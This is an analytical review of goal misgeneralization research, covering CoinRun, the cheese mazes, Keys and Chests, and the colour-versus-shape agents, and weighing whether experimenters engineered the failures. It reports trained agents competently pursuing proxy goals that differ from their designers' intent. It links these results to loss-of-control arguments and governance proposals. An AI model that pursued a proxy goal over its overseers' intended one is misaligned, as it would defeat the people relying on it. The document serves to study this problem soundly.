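However, the result fits the idea only loosely. We might expect a system that valued questions for their own sake to ask extra ones when there was one unknown, and Gopher did not. A simpler description is that the computer's first line was a question in all ten samples, and Gopher followed that pattern. The commenter who wrote "So of course it fails" raised a similar doubt. They found it awkward to ascribe goals to a language model and attributed the needless question to faulty pattern-matching. Both descriptions may be right in the weak sense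 of "goal" that these experiments use, since each predicts what Gopher will do. But showing that the model cares about gathering information would require more evidence.

The post also mentions many ideas that never became good enough for the paper. In one, the team guessed that a language model that had been summarizing news articles might learn that stating facts about the world is important, and so invent some when asked to summarize essays that contained none. The model did sometimes make things up, but the overall impression was that "it does weird stuff", not that it competently pursued a wrong goal.

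In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn and colleagues also found that an ambiguous design did not produce a single wrong goal. Agents in their simple environment generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and the choice between them was "often inexplicable".

### What the discarded examples do to the evidence

The discarded ideas are evidence against the view that experiments designed to produce goal misgeneralization always do so. They also weaken any estimate of how often it happens in general that is based on the published examples, because those include only the ideas that succeeded.

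Shah and colleagues deliberately selected examples that met three requirements. The system must do well in training and badly afterwards, it must visibly keep its abilities, and there must be some non-trivial task that it now performs almost as well as possible. The news summarizer did not meet the third requirement. These requirements make sense for a collection of clear examples, but they also exclude every case in which a system faced an ambiguous task and did the right thing.

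Suppose a team tries 20 ideas, and each has a 10% chance of producing a clean failure. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If each idea had a 50% chance, at least one success would be practically certain. So a paper with one good example is nearly as likely to appear if such designs seldom work as if they often do. Readers could begin to estimate the success rate if they knew how many ideas were tried, but Shah's team doesn't give that number.

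Selection can also weaken the evidence for the claim about position and object. In the earlier example, the result was four times as likely if agents favour positions as if they don't. Suppose the experimenters had been willing to try up to ten independent designs and publish the first one in which the agent preferred the position. With the same chances for each design, they would almost certainly have succeeded if agents favour positions, but would still have had an 89% chance if agents don't. The ratio drops from 4 to about 1.1, and the reader's confidence that agents favour positions rises only from 30% to 32%.

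Mayo calls such problems biasing selection effects. They are a large part of her case against statistical tests that rely only on such a ratio, since the ratio for the final design is 4 no matter how many other designs the experimenters discarded. Counting the whole search as the evidence, as in the calculation above, fixes the problem in this example, but only someone who knows about the search can do that.

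The account of discarded ideas comes from Shah's team and concerns its own examples, so the invented team doesn't describe the CoinRun experimenters. Langosco and colleagues saw the same behaviour with several random seeds, so a lucky training run is an unlikely explanation. But repeating a design with new seeds can't show whether the design itself was a lucky choice.

Selecting examples doesn't weaken a claim that needs only one case, or a well-measured claim about a single agent. Finding one black swan shows that black swans exist, even if it took a search of a hundred rivers. Shah and colleagues label the CoinRun videos on their website "cherry-picked", but they also measured their agent's average reward over 1,000 games. They then made the coin invisible, and the reward hardly changed. An agent that was looking for coins should have done worse, so this test could have refuted the claim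 that the agent was not looking for them.

### How later writers use the results

Whether the criticism succeeds depends on what a writer uses the experiments to prove, and this varies among later writers. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research survey with guidance from over 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) include the coin experiment in a box on how misalignment can arise. They use it as an example of a system that draws the wrong general lesson from its training. They make no claim about how often this happens, and elsewhere in the chapter they judge the evidence insufficient to determine whether current systems' behaviour would grow into a loss of human control.

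The criticism leaves this use alone. An illustration is allowed to be designed, and a reader can follow this one easily because the experimenters changed only the position of the coin. (Bengio and colleagues do describe the agent as going to the coin's original location, which is only one of several descriptions that fit what it did.)

Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, use the same experiments to support a much stronger claim, that sufficiently capable models can acquire internal goal structures that diverge from what developers specified. This is one premise of their argument that training alone can't keep AI agents aligned and that groups of agents need rules, monitoring and sanctions while they operate. They call goal misgeneralization studies the "most direct empirical evidence for spontaneous goal emergence", and cite CoinRun, the cheese mazes and Gopher's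 needless questions among others.

The criticism most weakens the claim that goal misgeneralization is "spontaneous". In CoinRun, researchers put every training coin at the end of the level, and in Monster Gridworld, they sped up the monsters until shields became worth collecting. The agents did settle on a proxy without anyone rewarding it as such, which supports part of the claim. But the experiments don't show that tied goals arise without such design, and a governance proposal for real systems would need evidence that they do. The agent that followed its partner to the wrong spheres is better evidence, because nobody had set out to produce that failure.

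The phrase "internal goal structures" has a separate problem, which doesn't depend on how the experiments were designed. Shah and colleagues' definition doesn't require a system to represent a goal internally. Langosco and colleagues state that their work "does not demonstrate or address" mesa-optimization, the internal search that worried Hubinger and colleagues. Pierucci and colleagues discuss mesa-optimization just before these experiments, so a reader could easily take CoinRun as evidence for it.

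Another commenter on *More examples of goal misgeneralization* drew a weaker conclusion about frequency, suggesting that systems can stay surprisingly competent while misgeneralizing in odd circumstances, but that this "isn't the default in most situations". One of the experimenters agreed that this was true of the systems of the time, but expected it to change as systems became more general and competent. That forecast may be right, but the designed examples can't support it because they didn't compare more and less general systems on the same task.

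In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) offer a more cautious way to count such results as evidence. They reviewed 19 studies of eight properties, including goal misgeneralization, that could contribute to a loss of control. Three members of the team independently rated whether each study measured the right thing, covered enough of it and would carry over to real use. To judge whether it would carry over, they asked, among other things, whether the experimenters' choices, including cherry-picking, could have shaped the outcome.

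Uuk and colleagues rated goal misgeneralization "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence points towards the property but has significant limitations. The label is not an estimate of probability. They gave no study of any of the eight properties a high rating for how well its findings carry over to real use. They had picked studies partly for their influence, and they suspect that their collection leans towards striking positive findings because null results attract less attention. Shah's team's news summarizer produced one such null result, which appears only in a few lines of a forum post.

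## Does the failure persist when the proxy is imperfect?

The failure persists in several experiments with an imperfect proxy, though usually in a milder form. The objection that experimenters built in the result depends on the proxy and the intended goal scoring exactly the same in training. When some training situations distinguish the two goals, the proxy scores worse, and a training method that always found the best-scoring policy would reject it. If agents still pursue the proxy, an exact tie can't be the whole explanation.

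How much this helps the experimenters depends on how common it was for training situations to distinguish the proxy from the intended goal. Such situations ranged from almost none in a game with monsters and shields to most of the training mazes in a search for cheese.

### Shields and keys

In Monster Gridworld, an agent earns 1 point for an apple and loses 1 for colliding with a monster. Shah and colleagues trained their main agent on games of 25 steps and tested it in games of 200 steps. In games that long, trained agents often destroy all the monsters early, and shields are useless after that. Over 100 test games, the agent trained on 25-step games collected more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step games. An agent trained on 100-step games behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200-step games, and once the monsters were gone it picked up shields about as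 often as an agent moving at random.

Shah and colleagues point out that even the 25-step games contain the information needed to tell the goals apart, since the agent sometimes gets a point for an apple and never gets one for a shield. This is true, but it weakens the critic's argument only slightly. A person who read a log of those games could work out that shields matter only for defence. The training method involves no such reasoning, and picking up a shield when monsters are around does lead to more reward. Training discourages hoarding shields only when there are no monsters around, and the short games contain very few such moments. The two goals are therefore almost tied during training.

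The critic has more trouble explaining the degree of the failure. Shah and colleagues describe a range of goals that would all lead to good performance in the short games, from preferring shields only when monsters are present to always preferring them. The agent ended up somewhere in the middle, and nothing in the game's design determined where.

Keys and Chests, which Matthew Barnett first suggested in 2019, has a similar structure. The agent walks through a maze and picks up any key it touches. If it touches a chest while holding a key, the chest opens and uses up the key. Only opening a chest earns a reward. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys and tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests.

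In training, every key was worth fetching because there was always a chest for it to open. Half the keys in the test were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it already held.

Langosco and colleagues offer their keys-and-chests experiment as an example of an imperfect proxy. An agent that only collected keys would earn no reward, so training would quickly eliminate it. They describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that the agent may have learned this goal because collecting keys is less sparse, meaning that an agent achieves it more often.

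However, training barely discourages this mixed goal. An agent that fetches a key too early still opens the chest, only later. At the discount of 0.999 per step that Langosco and colleagues used, a delay of 20 steps reduces the reward for that chest by about 2%.

It is also unclear how badly the agent performs on the intended goal. In a comment on the post by jbkjr and Langosco, adamShimi wondered whether the agent was collecting all the keys and then opening all the chests. If so, it would get nearly the full reward, only slightly later. Its average reward was much lower in the test than in training, but that comparison is fair only if both kinds of maze had the same number of chests the agent could open.

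### Moving the coin in 2% of levels

The CoinRun experiment with randomly placed coins gives a cleaner answer because Langosco and colleagues varied how often each agent saw the coin at a random place during training instead of at the end of the level. They then tested every agent in levels where the coin was always placed randomly, and counted a case of goal misgeneralization whenever the agent reached the end of the level without getting the coin.

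Goal misgeneralization became far less common when the coin was placed randomly in 2% of training levels, falling to about a third of its original rate according to adamShimi's reading of the published graph. Placing the coin randomly in more levels reduced it further.

The experimenters also calculated how often a policy that ignored the coin would hit it by accident. Even the agent that had never seen a misplaced coin in training failed less often than such a policy would. That agent may therefore have been somewhat drawn to the coin, although Shah and colleagues' own agent earned almost the same reward whether or not it could see the coin.

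The size of the improvement supports the critic, because the evidence against the proxy was very weak. The agent that Armstrong and colleagues trained in the usual way missed the coin in about 41% of levels with random coins. If 2% of training levels were like that, an agent that ran to the end would miss the coin in roughly 0.02 × 0.41, or 0.8%, of all training levels. A loss of less than 1% of the reward was enough to remove most of the failure. The failure therefore depended mostly on the perfect correlation in the original design, and anyone who expects real training data to contain a few exceptions might conclude that the problem would largely resolve without special effort.

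The remaining failures support the experimenters because these agents had already trained on levels of exactly the kind used in the test. In nearly all their other experiments, the agent first met the test conditions during the test. If the agents here used the standard set of 100,000 training levels, 2% is 2,000 levels with a randomly placed coin. An agent that still runs past the coin has failed despite direct and correct feedback in the same kind of situation. The improvement also shows that this kind of network can learn to go for coins, which makes it harder to dismiss the original result as a lack of ability.

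The agents also died or got stuck more often as the share of random coins rose. The commenter adamShimi guessed that a few random coins teach an agent that it must do something more complicated than run right, before it is skilled enough to do so. Langosco and colleagues measured these accidents in training levels, where the coin is usually at the end. If the agents had accidents as often in the test levels, some would have died before they could reach the end, and part of the apparent improvement would be due to deaths rather than better goals.

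### How rare is too rare?

The theorem by Abdel Sadek and colleagues also covers training with some distinguishing levels. In practice, training stops near the best policy rather than reaching it. Let ε be the largest shortfall in average reward at which training can stop, and let α be the share of training levels that are distinguishing. Rewards are scaled so that an agent can earn between 0 and 1 in each level. If α is no larger than ε, then training could stop at a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly in new levels and does badly on the intended goal.

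The reasoning takes only a few steps:

1. Take a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly in every level.
2. In levels that aren't distinguishing, it loses nothing, because whatever is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal.
3. In distinguishing levels it can lose at most 1, the whole reward.
4. Its average loss in training is therefore at most α × 1. If α is no larger than ε, training tolerates that loss.

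After training, distinguishing levels may be common, and the same policy then loses a great deal.

Suppose the designer of the five-cell corridor moves the coin from cell 5 to cell 1 in a small share of training games. In those games, the coin-seeker reaches the coin after one step and earns a reward of 0.9, while the right-goer earns nothing.

| Share of games with the coin in cell 1 | Coin-seeker's average reward | Right-goer's average reward | Shortfall |
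|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.731 | 0.722 | 0.009 |
| 10% | 0.746 | 0.656 | 0.090 |

If training allows a shortfall of 0.02, the agent that always goes right can still pass training when the coin moves in 1% of games, but not when it moves in 10%.

This extends the critic's argument beyond exact ties. If exceptions are rare enough, a proxy-seeker is still nearly as good as the best policy, so it should be no surprise that training sometimes settles for it. The theorem still doesn't show that training will do so. A larger α doesn't guarantee safety either. When 10% of levels are distinguishing, a proxy that loses only 0.1 in each of them could survive training that tolerates an average shortfall of just 0.01.

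To measure where the change happens, they built three small maze games and varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with 0% and 100% for comparison. They gave the agents ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels, then tested them only in distinguishing levels. In Cheese in the Corner, the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. In Cheese on a Dish, it usually shares a square with a dish. Their version of Keys and Chests has 3 keys and 10 chests in the usual levels, and 10 keys and 3 chests in the distinguishing ones.

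| Game | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the corner | About 10% |
| Keys and Chests | Collect keys | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| CoinRun (Langosco and colleagues) | Reach the end of the level | 2% removes most of the failure |

When distinguishing levels were rarer than this, the agents still did well in the usual levels, and in the distinguishing levels they earned a high score by the proxy goal. (Langosco and colleagues tried no share between 0% and 2%, so CoinRun's real threshold could be lower.)

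Cheese in the Corner is a reason not to be reassured by the CoinRun result. Agents still learned to go to the corner when 1% of levels, from the start of training, distinguished the corner from the cheese. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues used training methods that look for the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score and repeat them more often, the agents learned to go for the cheese even at 1%. The network could therefore learn from the distinguishing levels, but ordinary training produced them too rarely.

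Rarity alone also doesn't easily explain the thresholds. In both cheese games the agent gets 1 point for the cheese, and it can miss that point by pursuing the proxy in a distinguishing level. Yet one game needs about ten times as many distinguishing levels as the other. The rewards and frequencies alone could not have predicted this difference, so the outcome must also depend on what is easy for the network to learn. Training for much longer made the agents in Cheese on a Dish only slightly more robust. It should have helped more if only the number of distinguishing levels an agent had met mattered.

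The change is also gradual. Abdel Sadek and colleagues took one maze layout from Cheese in the Corner and moved the cheese from square to square. As the share of distinguishing levels in training rose, the agent got the cheese from more of the squares. Many trained agents fall between pursuing the corner and pursuing the cheese.

### Cheese anywhere in the corner region

Exceptions to the proxy were rare in the experiments so far, but Langosco and colleagues also ran one in which they were common. In their first maze experiment, the cheese was always in the top-right corner during training. When they later placed it randomly, the agent ignored it and went to the corner, much as the CoinRun agent had gone to the end of the level. They then trained more agents with the cheese at a random spot inside a square region in that corner, and varied the region's side from 1 to 16 cells.

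As the region grew, the agents got better at finding cheese placed anywhere in the maze. But they went on using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, which Langosco and colleagues found "somewhat surprising". (The full maze is at most 25 squares across.)

Placing the cheese within a 5 × 5 region already provides plenty of evidence that the corner square is not the goal. Some of the 25 squares are walls, but if 15 are open, the cheese is in the corner square in only one maze in 15. An agent that walked to that square and stopped would pick up some cheese on the way but would often miss it. The share of situations that distinguish the cheese from the corner is far higher than CoinRun's 2%, yet they did less to correct the agent.

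The difference probably comes from where the training levels placed the coin or cheese. CoinRun's random levels put the coin anywhere, just as the test did. No training maze had cheese outside the corner region, so the agent learned that the corner square wasn't the goal without seeing cheese far from it. Placement can't fully explain the difference, though, because the distinguishing levels in Cheese in the Corner did put the cheese elsewhere in the maze, and a 1% share of them was still too small.

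### What the agent with the 5 × 5 region learned

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied the agent trained with the 5 × 5 region. They looked at about 5,000 mazes with a decision square, where the paths to the cheese and to the corner separate. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of the mazes where the cheese was outside the 5 × 5 region.

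So this agent doesn't simply run to the corner. In most of the mazes that forced a choice, it went for cheese in places where it had never found any. Mini and colleagues then asked whether features of the maze could predict its choice. Someone who always guessed "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4% of the time, which removes nearly two fifths of the errors. The agent was more likely to go for the cheese in these conditions:

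- The cheese was close to the top-right corner in a straight line.
- The cheese was few steps away from the decision square.
- The cheese was close to the decision square in a straight line.

An agent that wants the cheese soon should care about the number of steps to it, because every step of delay reduces the reward. Once the number of steps is known, straight-line distance from the decision square should make no difference, since the agent can't walk through walls. Mini and colleagues suspect that it does, but they are less sure of its effect than of the effect of the number of steps, and it didn't help in some of their analyses of a second set of mazes.

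They also looked briefly at the agents trained with other regions. Agents trained with a 1 × 1 or 2 × 2 region never went for cheese outside the top-right 5 × 5 squares. For every region from 3 × 3 to 15 × 15, the further the cheese was from the corner, the less likely the agent was to reach it. So location still had some influence even when training had covered a large part of the maze.

Evidence from inside the network suggests that the agent notices the cheese even when it walks past it. About halfway through, the network computes 128 grids of numbers, called channels, which roughly preserve the layout of the maze. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels whose values were high at the cheese's location. To test whether the network uses these channels, they replaced their values with values from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when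 the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. They could also often draw the agent to a chosen part of the maze by raising just one of the 32,768 numbers in the 128 channels.

These channels are only part of the mechanism, because moving the actual cheese had a stronger effect than editing them. Still, the network had learned to locate the cheese and act on its location. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* (2023) examines the same network's last convolutional layer, near the output, where many channels correspond to moving up, down, left or right. Those channels lead the agent to the cheese when it is in the 5 × 5 region, but often lead to the top-right corner when the cheese is outside that region. Training with an imperfect proxy taught this network about cheese, but what it learned does not always control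 where the agent goes.

### Turner's argument

The agent trained with the 5 × 5 region doesn't reliably go to either the cheese or the corner. Alex Turner, who supervised the maze study, drew a broader conclusion from this in the comments on the forum post that preceded the paper, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Mini and colleagues, 2023). He argued against the common assumption that training selects the policies that earn the most reward and inductive biases only break ties between them. If that were true, he said, the 5 × 5 region should produce agents that always go to the cheese, because going to the corner often earns nothing.

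Turner accepted the usual account of tied goals for the case where the cheese is always in the corner square. But with the 5 × 5 region, "go to the corner" doesn't maximize the training reward or specify what the agent should do once it gets there. Turner concluded that the network had learned several goals that guide its behaviour in different circumstances, and that not all of them would earn the full reward if pursued alone. This fits shard theory, which Turner's team favours. On this view, training builds up a collection of context-specific tendencies instead of one overall goal.

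If that is right, it weakens the critic's argument, because a tie between two goals in training can't explain why an agent seeks the corner when seeking the corner worked less well in training than seeking the cheese.

Another commenter asked whether anybody really held the view that Turner was attacking. A policy that had memorized the right moves for every training maze would earn a perfect score, so if reward always came first, training should keep producing memorizers. The commenter had never seen anyone predict that, and it seemed clear to them that inductive biases do more than break ties. The closest the goal misgeneralization literature comes to the pure view may be the assumption in Friedl and colleagues' lemma that training can produce any agent that acts optimally in training, which they make to simplify a proof. Abdel Sadek and colleagues relax this assumption by allowing training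 to end with a policy that is only close to optimal.

Turner's argument has another weakness, which appears in the team's own data. A team member posted a map of how often the agent found the cheese at each location, and inside the 5 × 5 region the agent found it every time. So although "go to the corner" is a poor answer to the training problem, the policy the agent learned was an excellent one. Roughly, it heads for the top right and goes to the cheese if the cheese is near. In the training mazes this earns about as much reward as always heading for the cheese, and the two policies differ only when the cheese is somewhere it never was in training.

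The critic can therefore still argue that training left two goals tied. The experimenters broke the tie between going to the cheese and going to the corner square, but not the one between "always go to the cheese" and "go to the cheese when it is near the corner". Turner's point still holds as a warning against describing this agent as having learned to go to the corner, since it would have been penalized for pursuing that goal.

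But any test in unfamiliar situations leaves such a tie, because two policies can always agree on everything in training and differ on what comes later. This version of the criticism would therefore apply to every experiment on generalization, including those in which the agent does what its designers hoped. This agent went to the cheese in 71.4% of the mazes where it had to choose. The tie allows both outcomes, so it can't explain why the agent went to the cheese in some mazes and not in others.

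## Which proxy do agents learn when training leaves it open?

Even when a failure is easy to predict because training doesn't distinguish between two goals, which goal the agent learns can still be informative. Langosco and colleagues leave for future work the question of what kinds of proxies agents are most likely to learn. They expect proxies to be easier to learn than the intended goal, either because the proxies depend on simpler features or because the agent achieves them more often.

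It is hard to tell in advance which proxy is simpler, though. jbkjr and Langosco suggested that the CoinRun agent runs to the end of the level because moving right is a simple pattern of action, and that the same reason explains why the mouse goes to the corner of its maze. The commenter adamShimi replied that finding a way to the corner of a maze seems much more complex than always moving right.

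### A yellow gem or a red line

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on yellow lines, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. The agent could match the colour of its old target or the shape, but not both. Objects were placed at random in both training and test, so position could not guide its choice. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding trials in which it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem.

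jbkjr and Langosco had reported an earlier version, in which the training target was a yellow gem and the test offered a yellow star or a red gem. That agent almost always went for the star, so colour won again.

This may look as predictable as the CoinRun result, because colour is there in the pixels, whereas a network has to learn to recognize a shape from how the pixels are arranged. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) mention this explanation in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* before testing it. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) gives it good support. Scimeca and colleagues trained image classifiers on pictures of simple objects in which several cues, such as colour, shape and size, predicted the right label equally well, then tested them on pictures in which the cues disagreed. Three different kinds of network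 all relied on colour far more than on any other cue, and ten runs from different starting weights gave much the same ranking. Scimeca and colleagues think this happens because colour takes less information to describe, and many more settings of a network's weights produce simple rules than complicated ones.

But other evidence pointed towards shape. In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Given an unfamiliar object, the networks matched it to an object of the same shape rather than the same colour 68% of the time on one set of test pictures and 97% on another. Shape and colour don't predict the labels equally well in photographs, however, and Ritter and colleagues attributed the result partly to the photographs and their labels. More recently, Brown and Young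 found that shape outweighed colour in another maze set-up. Colour was therefore a reasonable but uncertain guess for the yellow gem.

### Retraining the agent a thousand times

When Ramanauskas and Şimşek reran the original code, they noticed that the agent often couldn't see the objects it was supposed to choose between. The game draws each screen at 512 × 512 pixels and shrinks it to 64 × 64 before passing it to the agent. In a maze 25 squares across, that leaves each square two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, the line disappeared completely about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time.

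Shrinking the picture could explain a good part of the 89%, though probably not all of it. Suppose an agent ignores colour, goes to an object if it can see only that one, and picks at random if it can see both or neither. If the two objects disappear independently, the agent sees only the gem in 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, of levels, only the line in 10%, and both or neither in the remaining 50%. It would therefore reach the gem in 40% + 25%, or 65%, of levels without any preference for yellow.

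Ramanauskas and Şimşek then built a simpler maze without this problem. It is always 5 × 5 squares and has no dead ends, so the agent can always reach one object without crossing the other. The lines and gems have pure colours that match exactly, unlike those in the original maze. A training run took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, which made it practical to train over 1,000 agents and test them in over 10 million games.

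Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured preference by how often an agent reached one object before the other. An agent that pursues only one object will still sometimes run over the other on its way, so they tested an agent in mazes with a yellow line and an invisible object. It stepped on the invisible object about 20% of the time. An agent that pursues only one object should therefore reach it first in about 80% of games, and they treat 80% as a full preference. They measured competence by the number of steps an agent takes to reach an object, which averages about 4 for a trained agent and about 96 for one that moves at random.

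The forum version of *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* reports that the paper's first agent reached the gem before the red line in 81% of games. The agent still preferred the gem in a maze where it could see both objects.

They repeated the training with 100 random seeds, which also determined the mazes each agent trained on. Most of the agents strongly preferred the gem to the red line, though several competent ones had no preference. On this evidence alone, the claim that agents prefer colour to shape would have looked fairly solid.

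Then they offered the same 100 agents a green line instead of a red one, and many went for the line. The forum version highlights two fully capable agents, named after their seeds. Agent-3016 prefers the green line, while Agent-3472 prefers the yellow gem. With a blue line, all the agents preferred the gem again, though some became less competent.

A general preference for colour over shape can't explain why so many agents switched, because green and red lines are equally far from yellow in the numbers the agents receive.

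### Three eyes

The agent receives each picture as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue light. Yellow is a high number in the red and green grids and zero in the blue grid. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line from the red grid, the green grid or both. The forum version compares this to having three eyes, where one eye is often enough to solve the task.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that agents settle arbitrarily on one of these grids, and that this explains most of their choices. Against a black background, where a red line leaves no trace in the green grid, the idea has these consequences:

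| Choice in the test | Agent that relies on the green grid | Agent that relies on the red grid |
|---|---|---|
| Red line or yellow gem | Gem (the line is invisible) | Red line |
| Green line or yellow gem | Green line | Gem (the line is invisible) |
| Red line or green line | Green line | Red line |

If this is right, the agent sees only objects of certain colours and chooses among them by shape. In the green grid, a green line looks exactly like the yellow line from training, but a yellow gem has the wrong shape. An agent that relies on the green grid therefore seems to prefer colour when it chooses between a yellow gem and a red line, and shape when the line is green.

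Red and green are interchangeable in the table, but the first 100 agents responded to them differently. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that the game's background textures were the cause, because they contain unequal amounts of red, green and blue and so may make objects easier to find in one grid than another. They trained 100 new agents with plain black backgrounds, and the results for red and green lines became much more similar. These agents split roughly evenly when offered a red line and a green line. Many had no strong preference, which suggests they had learned to use both grids.

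The table also implies that agents that prefer green lines to red lines should prefer the gem to a red line. Across the 100 agents, the preference between the two lines accounted for 56% of the variation (R²) in the preference between the gem and the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected a tighter relationship. Agent-8894, for example, prefers the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem, which fits neither column of the table. They suggest that it may have learned to recognize the shape and also have a weaker preference for green.

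Another of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's predictions failed. They trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red grid shows the target, and expected no goal misgeneralization. A yellow line looks identical to a red one in the red grid, so agents offered a yellow line and a red gem should have gone to the line, but about half went to the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they can't explain this, though they suspect that some of these agents mistook green and blue lines for walls. If so, the green in the yellow line may have led some of them to avoid it.

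So the preference for colour over shape came partly from how the game shrinks and stores its pictures. It also depended on the experimenters' choice of red for the object of the wrong colour in both versions of their test. With a green line, they might have reported that agents often prefer shape. A reader who found the original result obvious because colour is easier to learn than shape would have made the wrong prediction for many of the agents offered a green line.

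### One agent in 512

Some agents in the plots looked odd, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 more agents to reach a white line on a black background. White shows up in all three grids, so there are more ways to solve the task. They tested every agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 games per pair, and searched the results for outliers.

Agent-439 was the only one of the 512 agents that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and was still highly capable. Agent-2875 did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue, and it strongly favored purple lines. Two other agents seemed to ignore the blue grid.

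A search through this many results will turn up something strange. One agent appeared to prefer cyan to yellow, yellow to purple and purple to cyan, but by margins so small that Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute the pattern to chance. Agent-439's behavior is harder to attribute to chance, which over 1,000 games will usually shift a measured preference by no more than about three percentage points. It is much less certain how often training produces such an agent, because one case in 512 is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 1 in 90 and 1 in 20,000.

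Experimenters who train only a few agents will usually miss an outlier like this. Langosco and colleagues used several seeds, which gives good evidence about the typical agent. But if one training run in 512 produces an outlier, a team that trains five agents has about a 1% chance of seeing it.

It is unclear whether larger models have similar outliers. The forum version cites the MultiBERTs project, whose 25 language models differed only in their seeds. On a test of gender stereotypes about jobs, their correlations ranged from about 0.2 to 0.7. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes and found that language modelling was largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. These comparisons didn't measure what goals a model pursues, and ten runs would rarely include a one-in-500 outlier.

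### Two proxies in one agent

The CoinRun agent has one part that chooses the next move and another that estimates value, the total reward the agent can expect from its present situation. (Engineers call these parts the actor and the critic, but in this report "critic" means someone who criticizes the experiments.) During training, moves that turn out better than estimated become more likely. But the value estimate doesn't choose the moves, so the agent can make moves that lower it.

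Langosco and colleagues compared the agent's value estimates across 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

This makes sense given the training. Later rewards counted for less, so a good estimate had to reflect how close the agent was to finishing. The coin was always next to the end wall, so the wall was as good a sign of this as the coin.

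Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. If the agent's moves had followed the value estimate, it should have stopped at the wall or gone back to it after passing through. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept going right and passed through, even though in a typical game the value estimate was highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall.

They conclude that the acting part learned to move right and the value part learned to favour the wall. Because the value estimate helps train the acting part, they describe moving right as a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

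The design of the levels did not require this split, and someone who had predicted only that the agent would go "to the end of the level" would not have known what it would do at a permeable wall.

The experiment gives stronger evidence that the two parts disagree than it does about which goal the agent is pursuing. In training, the game ended when the agent reached the coin beside the wall, so the agent never had a reason to learn to stop there. An agent that had learned to head for the wall might therefore also keep moving right after reaching it.

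A later study suggests a reason for the disagreement. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) trained agents whose acting and value parts had separate image-processing networks. Some of these agents played games from the same collection as CoinRun. The acting part tended to pick out information relevant to choosing actions, while the value part specialized in information about expected reward and how the game changes from one moment to the next. The finding doesn't apply directly to the CoinRun agent, whose two parts shared most of their image processing, but it supports the idea that choosing actions and estimating value favour different features.

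### Does the network notice the coin?

Attempts to look inside the network gave less clear results than the permeable-wall test. In 2020, Jacob Hilton and colleagues published *Understanding RL Vision*, a study of an agent trained on ordinary CoinRun levels. They looked for features, patterns of activity inside the network that respond to particular things in the picture, and estimated how each one affected the value estimate, the network's predicted chance of success. One feature responded to coins, and others to saws or left-facing walls. Coins seemed to raise the value estimate. In one case the network apparently mistook a curved yellow-brown shape next to a wall for a coin, and its value estimate rose from 95% to 98%.

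When jbkjr and Langosco put the agent from that study in levels with moved coins, it ignored the coins and went to the end, just as their own agent did. A reader of the study could easily have concluded that the agent was trying to get coins.

When they repeated the analysis on these levels, the coin generally no longer raised the value estimate. They found several features that mixed coins with other things, such as saws or coloured ground, rather than one feature for coins. They called these results "somewhat inconclusive", since the network seemed sensitive to the coin in some way that depended on the coin's surroundings.

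Hilton agreed with them about the agent's behaviour, but raised several points about the evidence from inside the network:

- There are two slightly different versions of CoinRun. The agent had trained on the original, and the levels with moved coins came from the later one. They were therefore even less familiar to the agent than jbkjr and Langosco may have realized.
- They had used the levels with moved coins both to select the most important features and to measure how those features affected the value estimate. A coin feature might still have had some effect, but too little to be selected.
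- If coins did matter less in these levels, the network might have been detecting them less well, or detecting them and giving them less weight. Hilton thought it was probably a mixture of both.
- The method illustrates each feature with the images that activate it most strongly. A feature that gives coins only a small weight can therefore look as though it is about coins.

The comparison of 950 images measures the value estimate directly, which avoids the problem of selecting features and makes it the better evidence that the estimate doesn't depend on the coin. But it can't show whether the network fails to detect a coin in an unusual place or detects it and gives it no weight.

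### Goals or image encodings?

That difference matters for another objection, that the choice of proxy tells us about image encodings and network design but little about goals. A reviewer of the colour and shape study came close to this objection, writing that the study could be a "microscopic examination of something irrelevant". The forum version quotes the remark and expresses complete agreement with it, along with hope for more work of the same kind.

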